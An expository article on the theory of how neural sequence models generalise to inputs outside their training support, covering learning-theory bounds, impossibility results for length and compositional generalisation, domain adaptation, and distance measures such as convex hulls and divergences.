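# Neural sequence models outside their training data: what can and cannot be guaranteed

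## What does it mean for an input to lie outside the training data?

A neural sequence model is a neural network that computes an output from a string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Language models are usually trained on next-token prediction. The model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the network's weights to give high probability to the tokens that did come next in the training text. A model can also learn to give one answer for a whole string, such as the sum of two written numbers. Most of the theory concerns a few designs. A transformer computes its output at each position from weighted averages over other positions in the string. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each. A state-space model also has a fixed-size memory, but updates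 it by a mostly linear rule, which makes training on long strings faster.

Theorists model the training strings as independent draws from a probability distribution over strings, called the training distribution. Its support is the set of inputs with positive probability (or, for continuous inputs such as vectors of real numbers, the set of inputs whose every neighbourhood has positive probability). Inputs outside this set are called out-of-support, and prediction on them is called extrapolation. Even a very large training sample would contain no such inputs, and so no direct evidence about them. A guarantee for extrapolation therefore has to rely on assumptions about the task or the model.

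### New, rare and impossible strings

A string can be absent from the training set and still be within the support of the training distribution. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to translate from United Nations documents. Another UN document is a new string from the same distribution, so ordinary statistical theory applies to it. Translation requests from the public follow a different distribution because they have more colloquial phrasing and different word frequencies. Many of these requests could still appear in a UN document, though very rarely, so they are within the support.

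Some strings are missing from the training data only because they are rare. A string with a probability of one in a billion has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a sample of a million strings, so a model trained on that sample will usually not have seen it, but a large enough sample would almost certainly contain it. Researchers often use the term "out-of-distribution" loosely to include such strings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives as an example of an out-of-distribution prompt the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be unlikely in training data but could appear there.

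Artificial languages give clear examples of impossible strings. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. No such string can begin with "abaa", because an a never follows a b, so this prompt has exactly zero probability under the training distribution. The trained model still completes it, as it does any prompt.

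It is not obvious what would make that completion correct. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) point out in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* that the training target is undefined for such an input. The correct probability of an output y given an input x is p(x, y)/p(x), which is zero divided by zero when p(x) = 0. The sum of two numbers, by contrast, is defined whether or not anyone trained on them. For next-token prediction, a standard of correctness has to come from outside the training distribution. Reizinger and colleagues check whether the completed string has as many a's as b's, which is the only rule of the language that a string starting with "abaa" can still satisfy.

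### Why support is hard to pin down for text

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of 20 tokens. The Pile, a public corpus of web pages, books and code, has 334 billion tokens according to *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024), so it can contain at most 334 billion of these strings. Merrill and colleagues took Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cutoff date and searched the Pile for every run of tokens in them. They found that 98% of the ten-token runs and practically all of the 100-token runs were new, although they regard both kinds of text as coming from the same distribution as the Pile. A string of ten or more tokens is therefore normally absent from the training data even when it comes from the same distribution, so its absence is no evidence that it is out of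 support.

It can also be a mistake to assume that text set aside for testing is new. Merrill and colleagues sampled documents from the Pile's held-out validation set and found that a quarter shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data. They suspect contamination, since an overlap that long should be extremely rare by chance.

Some papers nevertheless treat the set of observed inputs as the support. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines an out-of-support test distribution in terms of probability zero under the training distribution, but it also uses one symbol for both the training domain and the set of inputs in the training set. This matters little for functions of a few real variables, because a large sample fills the support densely. For text, treating the training set as the support would put nearly every new sentence out of support, which would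 make the term useless.

Nobody can write down the distribution behind web text. If someone might type any string, the distribution's support includes every string, and no input lies outside it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that truly out-of-distribution data are hard to define for models with massive training sets, and instead uses a small character-level model trained on TinyStories, a corpus of short stories generated by GPT-4. Those stories should contain no typing errors, so the test strings include them, one per altered word. Strictly, even these strings are only rare, not outside the support, because a language model that generates text by sampling normally gives every token some tiny probability.

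Support can also depend on what the user wants. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, call an instruction supported if pretraining, the initial training on a large corpus, paired it with the intended task with positive probability. For example, a writer of Indian English may ask a colleague to "revert with the numbers", meaning "reply". A model's training data may often use "revert" for undoing changes to code but never for replying. Tong and colleagues add that an instruction with a positive but extremely small probability may be effectively unsupported, since it appears too rarely in a finite corpus for the model to learn which task it refers to. Müller and colleagues make the same point about trained networks in general, noting that inputs with probability very close to zero are hard to distinguish in practice from inputs with probability exactly zero, because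 neither kind is typically in the training data.

Length is the only property that has a sharp boundary even for large language models. If a developer cuts every training string at 8,000 tokens, any longer string has a probability of exactly zero under the training distribution. Theorems about out-of-support inputs therefore apply literally to length limits, artificial languages and controlled arithmetic. They apply at best approximately to unusual web text, which is very rare under the training distribution rather than impossible.

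### The guarantee for strings from the same distribution

For new strings from the training distribution, statistical learning theory has a firm guarantee. It starts from a hypothesis class H, the set of functions that the learner may output. For a neural network this is one function for each setting of the weights. Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so every class that anyone uses on a computer is in effect finite, as Zhang (2019), in *The PAC learning model*, observes. The guarantee also assumes realizability: the true function belongs to H. Suppose that the learner picks any function in H that fits all m training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the error rate of that function is at most

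(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

To prove this, let μ denote the quantity above. A function with an error rate above μ gets one random example right with probability below 1 − μ, and all m training examples right with probability below (1 − μ)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−μm). There are at most |H| such functions, so the chance that at least one of them fits all the training data is at most |H|e^(−μm), which equals δ for this value of μ.

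For a class of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, as many as 1,000 bits can specify, with m = 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, ln|H| is 693 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so the bound is 698/100,000, or about 0.7%. Without realizability, the learner can only aim to come close to the best function in H. Zhang's bound for that case limits the learner's error rate to at most √(2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/m) above that function's, or about 12 percentage points with the same numbers.

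Real networks are much larger than 1,000 bits. For a network with a million 64-bit weights, ln|H| is about 44 million, so with 100,000 examples the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 444. This bound is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1.

The figure of 0.7% in the smaller case applies only to strings from the training distribution. The error rate in the theorem is the probability of a wrong output on a fresh draw, so strings of probability zero do not affect it. If a function fits the data and we change its output on every out-of-support string, its fit to the training data and its error rate stay the same. If H also contains the altered function, the learner has no evidence against it. Increasing m drives the bound towards zero but still does not rule out the altered function.

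### Realizability and identification

Even a class H with only two functions can have this problem. Suppose one is ordinary addition and the other is truncated addition, which keeps only the last ten digits of the result. If the training inputs are pairs of numbers with at most nine digits, every sum is below two billion and fits into ten digits, so the two functions agree on every possible training input. Realizability holds, and the bound for 100,000 examples is an error rate of about 0.005%. A learner that picks truncated addition meets that bound with no errors, but it will get every sum of ten billion or more wrong.

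This learner lacks identification. A function is identified when it is the only one in the class that fits the training data, which determines the behaviour on every input. Here, one training example with two eleven-digit numbers would be enough. Identification is much harder for richer classes, and if H contains every function, it is impossible outside the support, as the impossibility theorems make precise.

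Realizability has a weaker and a stronger version. Zhang's condition requires only that some function in H has zero error under the training distribution. In the example above, a class containing only truncated addition would satisfy it. Results about extrapolation require the class to contain the true function on all inputs. *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (Ahuja and Mansouri, 2024) assumes this stronger version.

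In practice, outputs that the training data leave open do vary from one training run to the next. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks on data with only two distinct inputs, 0 and 1, each labelled with its own value. All the networks predicted well at both inputs. Inputs between 0 and 1 were outside the support of the training distribution, even though they lay between two training points, and there the networks' outputs varied widely with the random seed. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the inputs during training made the networks much more predictable on this interval. Gaussian noise gives every neighbourhood on the line positive probability, so it brings the inputs between 0 and 1 into the support.

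### Longer strings and new combinations

Researchers have mostly studied two forms of extrapolation. Length generalisation means producing correct output on strings longer than any seen in training, as when a model trained on sums of nine-digit numbers correctly adds twenty-digit ones. Compositional generalisation means producing correct output on unseen combinations of tokens that were each seen in training. If the training distribution produces "red square", "red circle" and "blue square" but never "blue circle", a model generalises compositionally if it handles "blue circle" correctly. *Facts in Stats* (2025) applies the same kind of test to sentence templates and facts, training a model on some template–fact pairs and testing it on held-out pairs.

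Ahuja and Mansouri give an example in which a model learns to multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. The training pairs all come from a diamond in the middle of the unit square, where |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| ≤ ½, but the test covers the whole square, which has twice the diamond's area. The pair (0.9, 0.9) lies outside the diamond, although 0.9 does occur in training in either position, for instance with 0.5. Netanyahu and colleagues call this situation "out-of-combination" and treat it as a special case of out-of-support prediction. The prospects are better than in the general case because each part of the input is familiar, so an assumption about how the parts combine can extend what the model learns in the diamond to the corners.

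Ahuja and Mansouri's definitions both require zero error and assume infinitely many examples from the training distribution. This assumption excludes errors due to a small sample, which the finite-class bound already addresses, and leaves only the question of whether a model's behavior on the support of the training distribution determines its behavior outside it.

### How much a guarantee can promise

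The strongest possible guarantee is zero error on every input. It requires that the model class contain the true function and that the data be sufficient to identify it.

A worst-case guarantee allows some error but caps it for every input, or every target function, in a stated set. For example, it might guarantee an output within 0.1 of the truth on every string of up to 1,000 tokens. Often the set consists of all inputs within some distance of the support, so the guarantee depends on how distance is measured. Arjovsky instead takes the worst case over a family of test distributions, and one of his examples shows that a predictor can do well in training but very badly in the worst case. A quantity Y equals X₁ plus noise, and a second measurement X₂ equals β times Y plus noise, where X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1. If β is 10 in training, the predictor X₂/10 has a mean squared error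 of 0.01, compared with 1 for the predictor X₁. If β is −200 at test time, the error of X₂/10 rises to about 882, while that of X₁ is still 1. When β can take any value, every linear predictor that gives X₂ a nonzero weight has an unlimited worst-case error, and X₁ has the smallest error among the linear predictors that ignore X₂. The choice of set matters as much as the cap, and Arjovsky notes that the problem becomes futile if the set includes test distributions that have nothing to do with the training data.

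The weakest guarantee is a small average error on a named test distribution. Netanyahu and colleagues prove that, for new combinations, the average error on the test distribution is at most a constant times the average error in training, if the function has a suitable structure and the training data cover enough of the combinations. The finite-class bound is also of this type, with the training distribution as the test distribution. However, a model with an average error rate of 1% over a million equally likely strings can give wrong outputs for 10,000 of them, and a user who sends mainly those strings will nearly always get a wrong output.

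## Why can nothing be guaranteed without assumptions?

Let f and g be two possible true functions, where g equals f on the support of the training distribution and f + c everywhere else, for some nonzero number c. Every possible training example has the same label under both, so a learner receives the same data and returns the same function h whichever is true. At any input outside the support, the two correct outputs differ by |c|, so h is off by at least |c|/2 under one of them. If the hypothesis class contains such a g for every c, no finite error bound can hold outside the support for every target in the class. When the outputs are yes-or-no labels, g instead has the opposite label to f outside the support, and h is wrong at each such input under either f or g.

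Truncated addition is a rival of this kind to ordinary addition, except that the gap between them varies from sum to sum. Like extra training data, a better algorithm does not help, because the argument applies to any learner as long as the class contains both functions. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that excludes g.

### Restricting the class by architecture or continuity

The choice of architecture may not be enough to exclude g. Ahuja and Mansouri consider deep sets, networks that apply one function to each token, add up the results and apply a second function to the total. The order of the tokens does not affect the output, which suits tasks such as adding or multiplying a list of numbers. If both functions are unrestricted, deep sets can express a large family of order-independent functions, and Ahuja and Mansouri take the class of all such functions. Their rival equals f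 on lists up to the training length and f + c on longer lists. Reordering a list does not change its length, so the rival is order-independent and belongs to the class. For example, if the training lists have at most ten numbers, the rival to addition with c = 7 gives correct sums for lists of up to ten numbers and sums that are 7 too high for longer lists.

The same construction shows that generalisation to new combinations cannot be guaranteed without assumptions. In the multiplication example, the rival equals the product inside the diamond and the product plus c in the corners of the square. Ahuja and Mansouri also sketch how the argument applies to a simplified transformer with unrestricted internal functions, which is very similar to a deep set when its attention does not depend on the current token.

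For real-valued inputs, allowing only continuous functions rules out sudden jumps at the edge of the support, but it still guarantees nothing beyond it. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) prove this in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. They study the prediction of a number Y from measurements X when hidden factors may influence both. The test distributions come from interventions, which replace the mechanism that produces X but leave the effect of X on Y unchanged. If the class contains all continuous functions and the interventions produce values of X that fill some region outside the training support, then for every predictor and every number c, there is a model that matches the training distribution exactly and under which the predictor's worst-case mean squared error exceeds the best achievable value by at least c. This holds even if the training distribution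 determines the effect of X on Y everywhere on the support, because another continuous function can equal the true function up to the edge of the support and then move away from it as steeply as needed.

Christiansen and colleagues instead assume that any two functions in the class that agree on the support agree everywhere. Linear functions have this property if the support is varied enough, and so do smooth functions that continue as straight lines beyond the support. Under this assumption, and with conditions on how the interventions treat the hidden factors, they prove that generalisation is possible even to test distributions arbitrarily far from the training distribution. If we assume only a limit K on the slope of the functions, two functions that agree on the support can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ from it, so the guarantee weakens as the distance grows.

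### Four goals for a learner

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that even a class of three functions can be too large for a guarantee, though it is far smaller than the class of all order-independent functions or the class of all continuous functions.

The inputs form an infinite set Ω whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite strings can. Each function in the class H gives every input the label 0 or 1, and the true function belongs to H. A domain hierarchy is a sequence of finite sets of inputs X₁, X₂, X₃, …, each containing the one before, which together cover Ω. At level n, the learner receives the correct label of every input in Xₙ. It succeeds if it returns a function that is correct on all of Ω. In the length hierarchy, Xₙ contains every string of up to n tokens, but a hierarchy could also order inputs by difficulty or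 by the number of reasoning steps they need.

This setting favors the learner, which knows H and sees every label in Xₙ without noise. Yang and colleagues define four goals, each of which requires the learner to always be right after some number of levels N. The goals differ in what N may depend on.

| Goal | N may depend on | Achievable exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | the target and the hierarchy | H is countable |
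| A2 | the hierarchy only | H is finite |
| A3 | the target only | Ω is finite |
| A4 | neither | Ω is finite |

The conditions for A3 and A4 assume that H has more than two members.

A class is countable if its members can be put in a numbered list. For A1, the learner fixes such a list and always returns the first function on it that fits the labels seen so far. If the target is number m, each of the m − 1 functions before it differs from the target on some input. The hierarchy eventually includes all these inputs, after which the learner returns the target. Conversely, a learner that finds every target must return each one after some finite set of labelled inputs. There are only countably many such sets, so H must be countable.

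Programs are finite strings, so the class of all yes-or-no functions that programs can compute is countable, and A1 is achievable for it in principle. But A1 gives the user no way to tell when the learner has reached the target. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a class containing the zero function, which labels every input 0, and the singleton indicators h₁, h₂, h₃, …, where hᵢ labels input i with 1 and all others with 0. Suppose inputs arrive in numerical order and the learner has the zero function first on its list. If the target is the zero function, the learner is right from the first level. But after n levels the data are also consistent with hₙ₊₁, hₙ₊₂ and infinitely many others, so they never identify the zero function. If the target is h₁₀₀₀, the learner sees the same labels for the first 999 levels and wrongly returns the zero function. The data identify the target only when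 the learner reaches input 1,000 and sees the label 1.

A2 requires one level that works for every target. If H is finite, it has finitely many pairs of distinct functions, and the two functions in each pair differ on some input. Once the hierarchy includes one such input for every pair, only one function in H can fit the data. Conversely, if a common level N exists, no two targets can agree on all of X_N, since the learner would have to return two different functions from the same data. A finite set X_N has only 2^|X_N| possible labellings, where |X_N| is the number of inputs in it, so H is finite.

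A2 is therefore achievable for a neural network of fixed size, because on any computer such a network can compute only finitely many functions. If the true function is one of them, then there is some length for which the labels of all strings up to that length determine the labels of all longer strings. We can't calculate that length just from knowing that the class of functions is finite, though researchers have calculated bounds for particular classes. Supplying every label also takes a great deal of data, since even a vocabulary of two tokens gives more than two quadrillion strings of up to 50 tokens.

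### Why three functions are enough

A3 and A4 require a number of levels that works for every hierarchy, just as the finite-class bound gives a sample size that works for every training distribution. Yang and colleagues prove that no such number of levels exists for any class of three or more functions on an infinite set of inputs.

Suppose A3 is achievable. Take two functions f and g in H, and let M be the larger of the numbers of levels their targets need. If f and g agreed on M or more inputs, some hierarchy would have M of those inputs as its set at level M. The learner would then see the same labels under both targets and would have to return both f and g, which is impossible. So any two functions in H agree on only finitely many inputs. Now take three functions h₁, h₂ and h₃ in H. Each input has only two possible labels, so at least two of the three functions agree on it. Every input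 is therefore in the set where h₁ and h₂ agree, the set where h₁ and h₃ agree, or the set where h₂ and h₃ agree. All three sets are finite, so Ω is finite, which contradicts the assumption that it is infinite. A4 is stronger than A3, so it is impossible too.

This argument does not apply to a class of two functions that agree on only finitely many inputs. For instance, if one function always gives the opposite label from the other, a single labeled example determines which is true.

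One example is a class of three functions on strings of a's and b's, where h₁ tests whether the number of a's is even, h₂ whether the length is even, and h₃ whether the string begins with a. In the length hierarchy, the two one-letter strings are enough to tell all three apart, because the labels from h₁, h₂ and h₃ are 0, 0 and 1 for "a" and 1, 0 and 0 for "b". But h₁ and h₂ agree on every string with an even number of b's, and there are infinitely many of those. If the data is reordered so that a billion such strings come first, the learner still cannot tell h₁ from h₂ after seeing all of them, even though the class is the same.

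Yang and colleagues state this in general as a no-free-lunch theorem. For any class of more than two functions and any number M, there is a hierarchy that adds one input per level and on which every learner fails to find some target by level M. The hierarchy is the same for all learners, but the missed target may differ between them. Classical no-free-lunch theorems concern a learner that must handle every possible labelling of the inputs, so the usual remedy is to restrict the class of functions. Here, restricting the class to three functions does not help, because the missing assumption must connect the observed inputs to the unobserved ones.

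For infinite classes, Yang and colleagues measure the complexity of each function by a whole number, such as the length of its shortest program, so that only finitely many functions have complexity at most s. Let N(s) be the first level at which every two different functions of complexity at most s have different labels on some input. For the length hierarchy, this is the length complexity of the class. The class does not fix how fast N(s) grows. For any countably infinite class and any non-decreasing function B(s) that grows without limit, they construct a hierarchy on which N(s) exceeds B(s) for all sufficiently large s. This holds even if B grows too fast for any program to compute.

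The construction starts with two functions that agree on infinitely many inputs. It then finds a more complex pair that agrees on everything in the hierarchy so far and on infinitely many of the inputs where the first pair agrees. Such a pair exists because infinitely many complex functions share the same labels on a finite set, and by the three-hypotheses argument, two of any three of them agree as required. The construction then adds inputs on which the functions in each pair agree until it has delayed the separation of the simpler pair long enough, and repeats the process with the more complex pair. It also adds one input from a fixed list at each stage so that every input eventually appears.

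The data can also come in an unusually favourable order. Yang and colleagues show that for any numbered list of functions, some hierarchy separates the first m of them by level m, because each level can include the inputs on which the next function differs from the earlier ones. But building that hierarchy requires knowing where the functions differ. If no algorithm can decide whether two descriptions in the class define the same function, no computable bound on N(s) exists for any hierarchy that a program can list. If such a bound existed, an algorithm could decide this by comparing the two functions on every input up to the bound.

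A theorem about length generalisation therefore applies to data ordered by length, and may not hold for the same transformer when the data are ordered by recursion depth or by how hard a theorem is to prove.

### Random samples and small errors

Training data are usually random samples, not complete sets of labelled inputs, and users may tolerate a small error rate. Yang and colleagues also treat this case, with a training distribution Q and a test distribution P. If Q gives every input positive probability and H is finite, there is a sample size, the same for every target and every P, beyond which a learner finds the target with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds because any two functions in H differ on a set of inputs with positive probability under Q, so a large enough sample will probably contain, for each pair, an input on which the two differ. If H has M functions and α is the smallest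 of these probabilities, the chance that a sample of size n contains no such input for some pair is at most M(M − 1)(1 − α)ⁿ.

Full support removes the impossibility, but this sample size can still be very large when some inputs are rare. With three functions, α equal to one in a billion and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 6.4 billion examples.

If Q does not have full support, the guarantee can fail however large the sample is. Suppose that H has at least three members and P gives every input positive probability. Yang and colleagues prove that there is a distribution Q with infinite support, and an error level ε above zero, such that for every learner and every sample size, there is a target on which the learner's error exceeds ε with probability at least one half. The proof again uses two functions that agree on infinitely many inputs, and Q produces only those inputs. Wherever the two functions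 differ, the function the learner returns is wrong for at least one of the two targets. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least Δ, the probability under P that the two functions differ, so at least one is Δ/2 or more.

In the example with a's and b's, let Q produce only strings with an even number of b's. Let P choose a length at random, giving every length positive probability, and then choose each letter by a fair coin toss. Half of the test strings have an odd number of b's, so Δ is ½, and every learner has an error rate of at least 25% either when h₁ is true or when h₂ is. Δ may be tiny in other cases. If the two functions differ on a single string with a test probability of one in a billion, the theorem excludes only an error rate below one in two billion. The theorem also shows only that a bad Q exists for each class. It does not establish whether a particular corpus is like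 that.

### Unlabelled test data and support overlap

In earlier work on domain adaptation, the learner has both labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution, such as a new kind of product review that nobody has rated yet. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, ask which assumptions about the two distributions such learning needs. The assumptions they examine include that the two distributions of unlabelled inputs are close and that one classifier in the class has low error on both distributions.

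The strings of a's and b's show why a small distance between the training and test distributions matters. Suppose the training strings have an even number of b's and the test strings an odd number. The inputs change but the labelling rule does not, a condition known as covariate shift, and the true function makes no errors on either set. Still, the learner could not choose between h₁ and h₂, however many unlabelled test strings it saw. It also matters that some classifier has low error on both distributions. If the training and test inputs have the same distribution but every label is reversed at test time, the distance between the unlabelled distributions is zero, yet a classifier that is perfect in training is always wrong in the test.

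Even with strong assumptions, a guarantee may require many examples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) find that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even if the true function belongs to a small class. They also describe settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are often much easier to obtain than labelled ones.

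Some methods try to make the distance small by training a network to represent training and test inputs in the same way. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which this fails despite a small training error. Such failures are possible because matching the inputs does not guarantee that the labels match. Suppose that training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 with label 1 above 0.5, while test inputs are uniform between 10 and 11 with label 1 below 10.5. Subtracting 10 from each test input makes the two input distributions identical, but the rule learned in training then gets practically every test label wrong.

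Linear classification needs an assumption about support even though its hypothesis class is very restricted. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) consider labels that depend, apart from random noise, only on which side of a hyperplane an input's "invariant" features lie. Invariant features are those whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. If their training values are bounded and lie at some distance from the hyperplane, every deterministic algorithm has more error than necessary in some new environment.

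Suppose an input has two such features, x₁ and x₂, and the label is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. In training, x₁ lies between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, and x₂ lies between −1 and 1. A rival rule that predicts 1 when x₁ + x₂/10 is positive fits all the training labels, because x₂/10 is too small there to change the sign. At the test point (1, −20), the true label is 1, but the sum is −1, so the rival predicts 0. Ahuja and colleagues therefore require support overlap, meaning that in new environments the invariant features take only values that they took in training.

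Linear regression does not have this requirement. If the training labels were the value of x₁ rather than just its sign, the rival would give 1.1 instead of 1 at the point (1, 1), and the data would rule it out. Numerical labels from a small region can identify a linear function even when yes-or-no labels would leave a range of hyperplanes possible.

### The reply that real learners have useful biases

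These arguments all show that a bad function fits the data, but not that training would select it. There is no reason to expect a network trained on addition to add 7 to every sum of more than ten numbers. Training is more likely to produce some of the functions that fit the data than others, and this bias may favour the true function. Ahuja and Mansouri acknowledge that a more careful argument would show that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, can reach solutions that fail, and they leave this to future work. They do report experiments in which high-capacity models fail.

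The bias provably helps in some cases. Ahuja and colleagues describe a classifier with two binary inputs, one that determines the label and one that tends to agree with the first. Any classifier that gives the determining input more weight than the other, in absolute terms, makes no errors in training, but only those that give the other input zero weight are guaranteed to stay correct if that input can later take arbitrary values. Gradient descent moves towards zero weight on the unreliable input, but slowly. When the inputs agree 90% of the time, adding a penalty on the variance of the output reduces the ratio of the unreliable input's weight to the determining input's weight to 0.001. After the same amount of time, ordinary training still has a ratio of at least 0.09. Ahuja and colleagues note that the classifier with the widest margin between the classes, which gradient descent approaches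 here, solves this example but not the general problem.

A bias can also lead training away from the target function. According to Ahuja and Mansouri, Abbe and colleagues found that training favours polynomials of the lowest possible degree. They used this to explain why networks fail to generalise to longer strings on parity, the task of deciding whether a count is odd or even.

The reply therefore requires proof of two claims. The first is that training, with the actual architecture, starting weights and stopping time, selects a particular function from all those that fit the data. The second is that this function is the true one outside the support. The training data cannot establish the second claim, because a learner with any bias returns the same function whether f or g is true. If the starting weights are random, the probability of each possible output is still the same whether f or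 g is true. The learner that lists the zero function first is right immediately if the target is the zero function, but wrong for 999 levels if the target is h₁₀₀₀. A learner that lists h₁₀₀₀ first does better on h₁₀₀₀ and worse on the zero function. Choosing between these learners requires an assumption about which targets occur.

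## How is distance from the training data measured, and what error bounds follow from it?

A common assumption connecting training inputs to inputs outside the support is that similar inputs have similar correct outputs. An error bound can then take the model's error on the training data and add a term that grows with distance. The distance is either from a single input to the training data or from the test distribution to the training distribution.

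### Distance from a single input

The simplest test checks each feature of an input separately. In *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019) count an input as extrapolation if at least one feature falls outside its range in the training data. If position is a feature and the training strings have at most 10 tokens, a 12-token string counts as extrapolation because positions 11 and 12 are outside that range. Dubois and colleagues assume that networks will fail on such values, so they use relative positions, which run from 0 for the first token to 1 for the last at every length. This puts the 12-token string within the training range, so the test result depends on how the designer encodes position.

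The range test misses new combinations of familiar values. In the multiplication example, where the training pairs fill a diamond inside the unit square, the pair (0.9, 0.9) passes because 0.9 occurs in each position somewhere in the training data. A stricter test uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The hull of the diamond is the diamond itself, so (0.9, 0.9) lies outside it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) tests whether a point is in the hull by using a computer to search for such weights. According to *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024), Courrieu first used the hull in 1994 as the region in which to trust a neural network's output.

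Neither test detects gaps in the support. Müller and colleagues trained networks on only the inputs 0 and 1, so the input 0.5 is within the range and the hull but outside the support.

For strings, a more direct measure is the distance to the nearest training string. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other, so it also applies to strings of different lengths. The strings "abab" and "baba" have a Hamming distance of 4 but an edit distance of 2, since deleting the first "a" and adding an "a" at the end turns the first string into the second. If the support contains every string of up to 8,000 tokens, a string of 8,500 tokens has an edit distance of 500 from the nearest string in the support. An embedding distance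 is the distance between the vectors that a network produces for two strings. It can be small for paraphrases, but it can also be zero for two strings with different correct answers.

A string can be far from every training string and still be in the support of the training distribution. Suppose the distribution is uniform over strings of 100 binary tokens, and the training set is a sample of a billion strings. About 1.9 × 10¹³ strings lie within a Hamming distance of 10 from any given string, so at most about 1.9 × 10²² strings are that close to a training string. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings in total, so a new draw has less than a one in 60 million chance of being that close.

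### Why almost every new point lies outside the convex hull

The convex hull has a similar problem when inputs have many dimensions. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) consider N training points and one new point, all drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that the new point lies in the training points' convex hull tends to 0 if N is below 2^(d/2)/d and to 1 if N is above it, according to a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi that they cite. For d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion points.

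The first half of the claim is true, but the second half is false as printed, because far more points are needed. Suppose the ball has radius 1 and is centred at the origin. If a point x is a weighted average of the training points xᵢ, then the same weighted average of the products x·xᵢ equals |x|², so at least one training point satisfies x·xᵢ ≥ |x|². This means x lies in the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to that xᵢ. Each smaller ball has a radius of at most ½, so it has at most 1/2ᵈ of the original ball's volume. There are N of them, so the probability that a new point is in the hull is at most N/2ᵈ. For an even chance, N must be at least 2^(d−1), which is about 6 × 10²⁹ when d = 100. With 11 trillion points and the same d, the probability is below 10⁻¹⁷.

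Real images show the same pattern. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512-number representation that a trained image network computes and kept a random subset of its coordinates. With 10 coordinates, 90% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were in the hull of a million training images. With 30 coordinates, only 1% were. They also show that data on a one-dimensional curve can have this problem if the curve winds through many dimensions, because the problem depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

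Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that whether test samples lie in the hull of the training set depends on how the samples are represented. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the activity of an image classifier's last hidden layer into a few numbers, and most test samples lay inside the hull in this compressed space. Both papers still conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of whether a model will generalise.

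For strings, the hull is even less informative. A string of binary tokens, written as a vector of zeros and ones, is a weighted average of such vectors only if every vector with a positive weight is identical to it. Every unseen string is therefore outside the hull of the training strings of the same length, whether it differs from a training string in one token or in all of them. The same holds for larger vocabularies if each token is written as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

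### Distances between distributions

Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution, and suppose that the correct output for each string is the same under both. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of strings. One such set is the set of strings on which a model h is wrong. Its error rates under the two distributions therefore satisfy

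err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + TV(P, Q).

If the supports are disjoint, the set of all training strings has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q. The total variation distance is then 1, its maximum, and the bound is vacuous.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over all strings x. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to even one string outside the support of P, even when the two supports overlap. Suppose 99% of the test strings come from P and 1% are longer than any training string. The KL divergence is infinite, but the total variation distance is only 0.01, so the error rate can rise by at most one percentage point. This guarantee holds because the longer strings are rare, and the model may still get all of them wrong. The KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. In this example, exchanging P and Q gives a divergence of about 0.01, because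 every training string can occur in the test.

Both measures are f-divergences, which have the form ΣP(x)f(Q(x)/P(x)) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. For total variation, f(t) is |t − 1|/2, and for the KL divergence it is t ln t. When the supports are disjoint, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is zero on every training string and infinite on every test string. The f-divergence then takes its maximum value, which depends only on f. So no f-divergence can distinguish test strings that are one token longer than the training strings from those that are a thousand tokens longer.

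The Wasserstein distance can make this distinction. It is the smallest average distance we must move probability to turn P into Q. If every test string is a training string with k extra tokens at the end, we can move each training string's probability to its extended version, at an edit distance of k. If all the training strings have the same length, no other plan has a smaller average distance, because every string has to gain k tokens. The Wasserstein distance is then exactly k, while the total variation distance is 1 for every k above zero.

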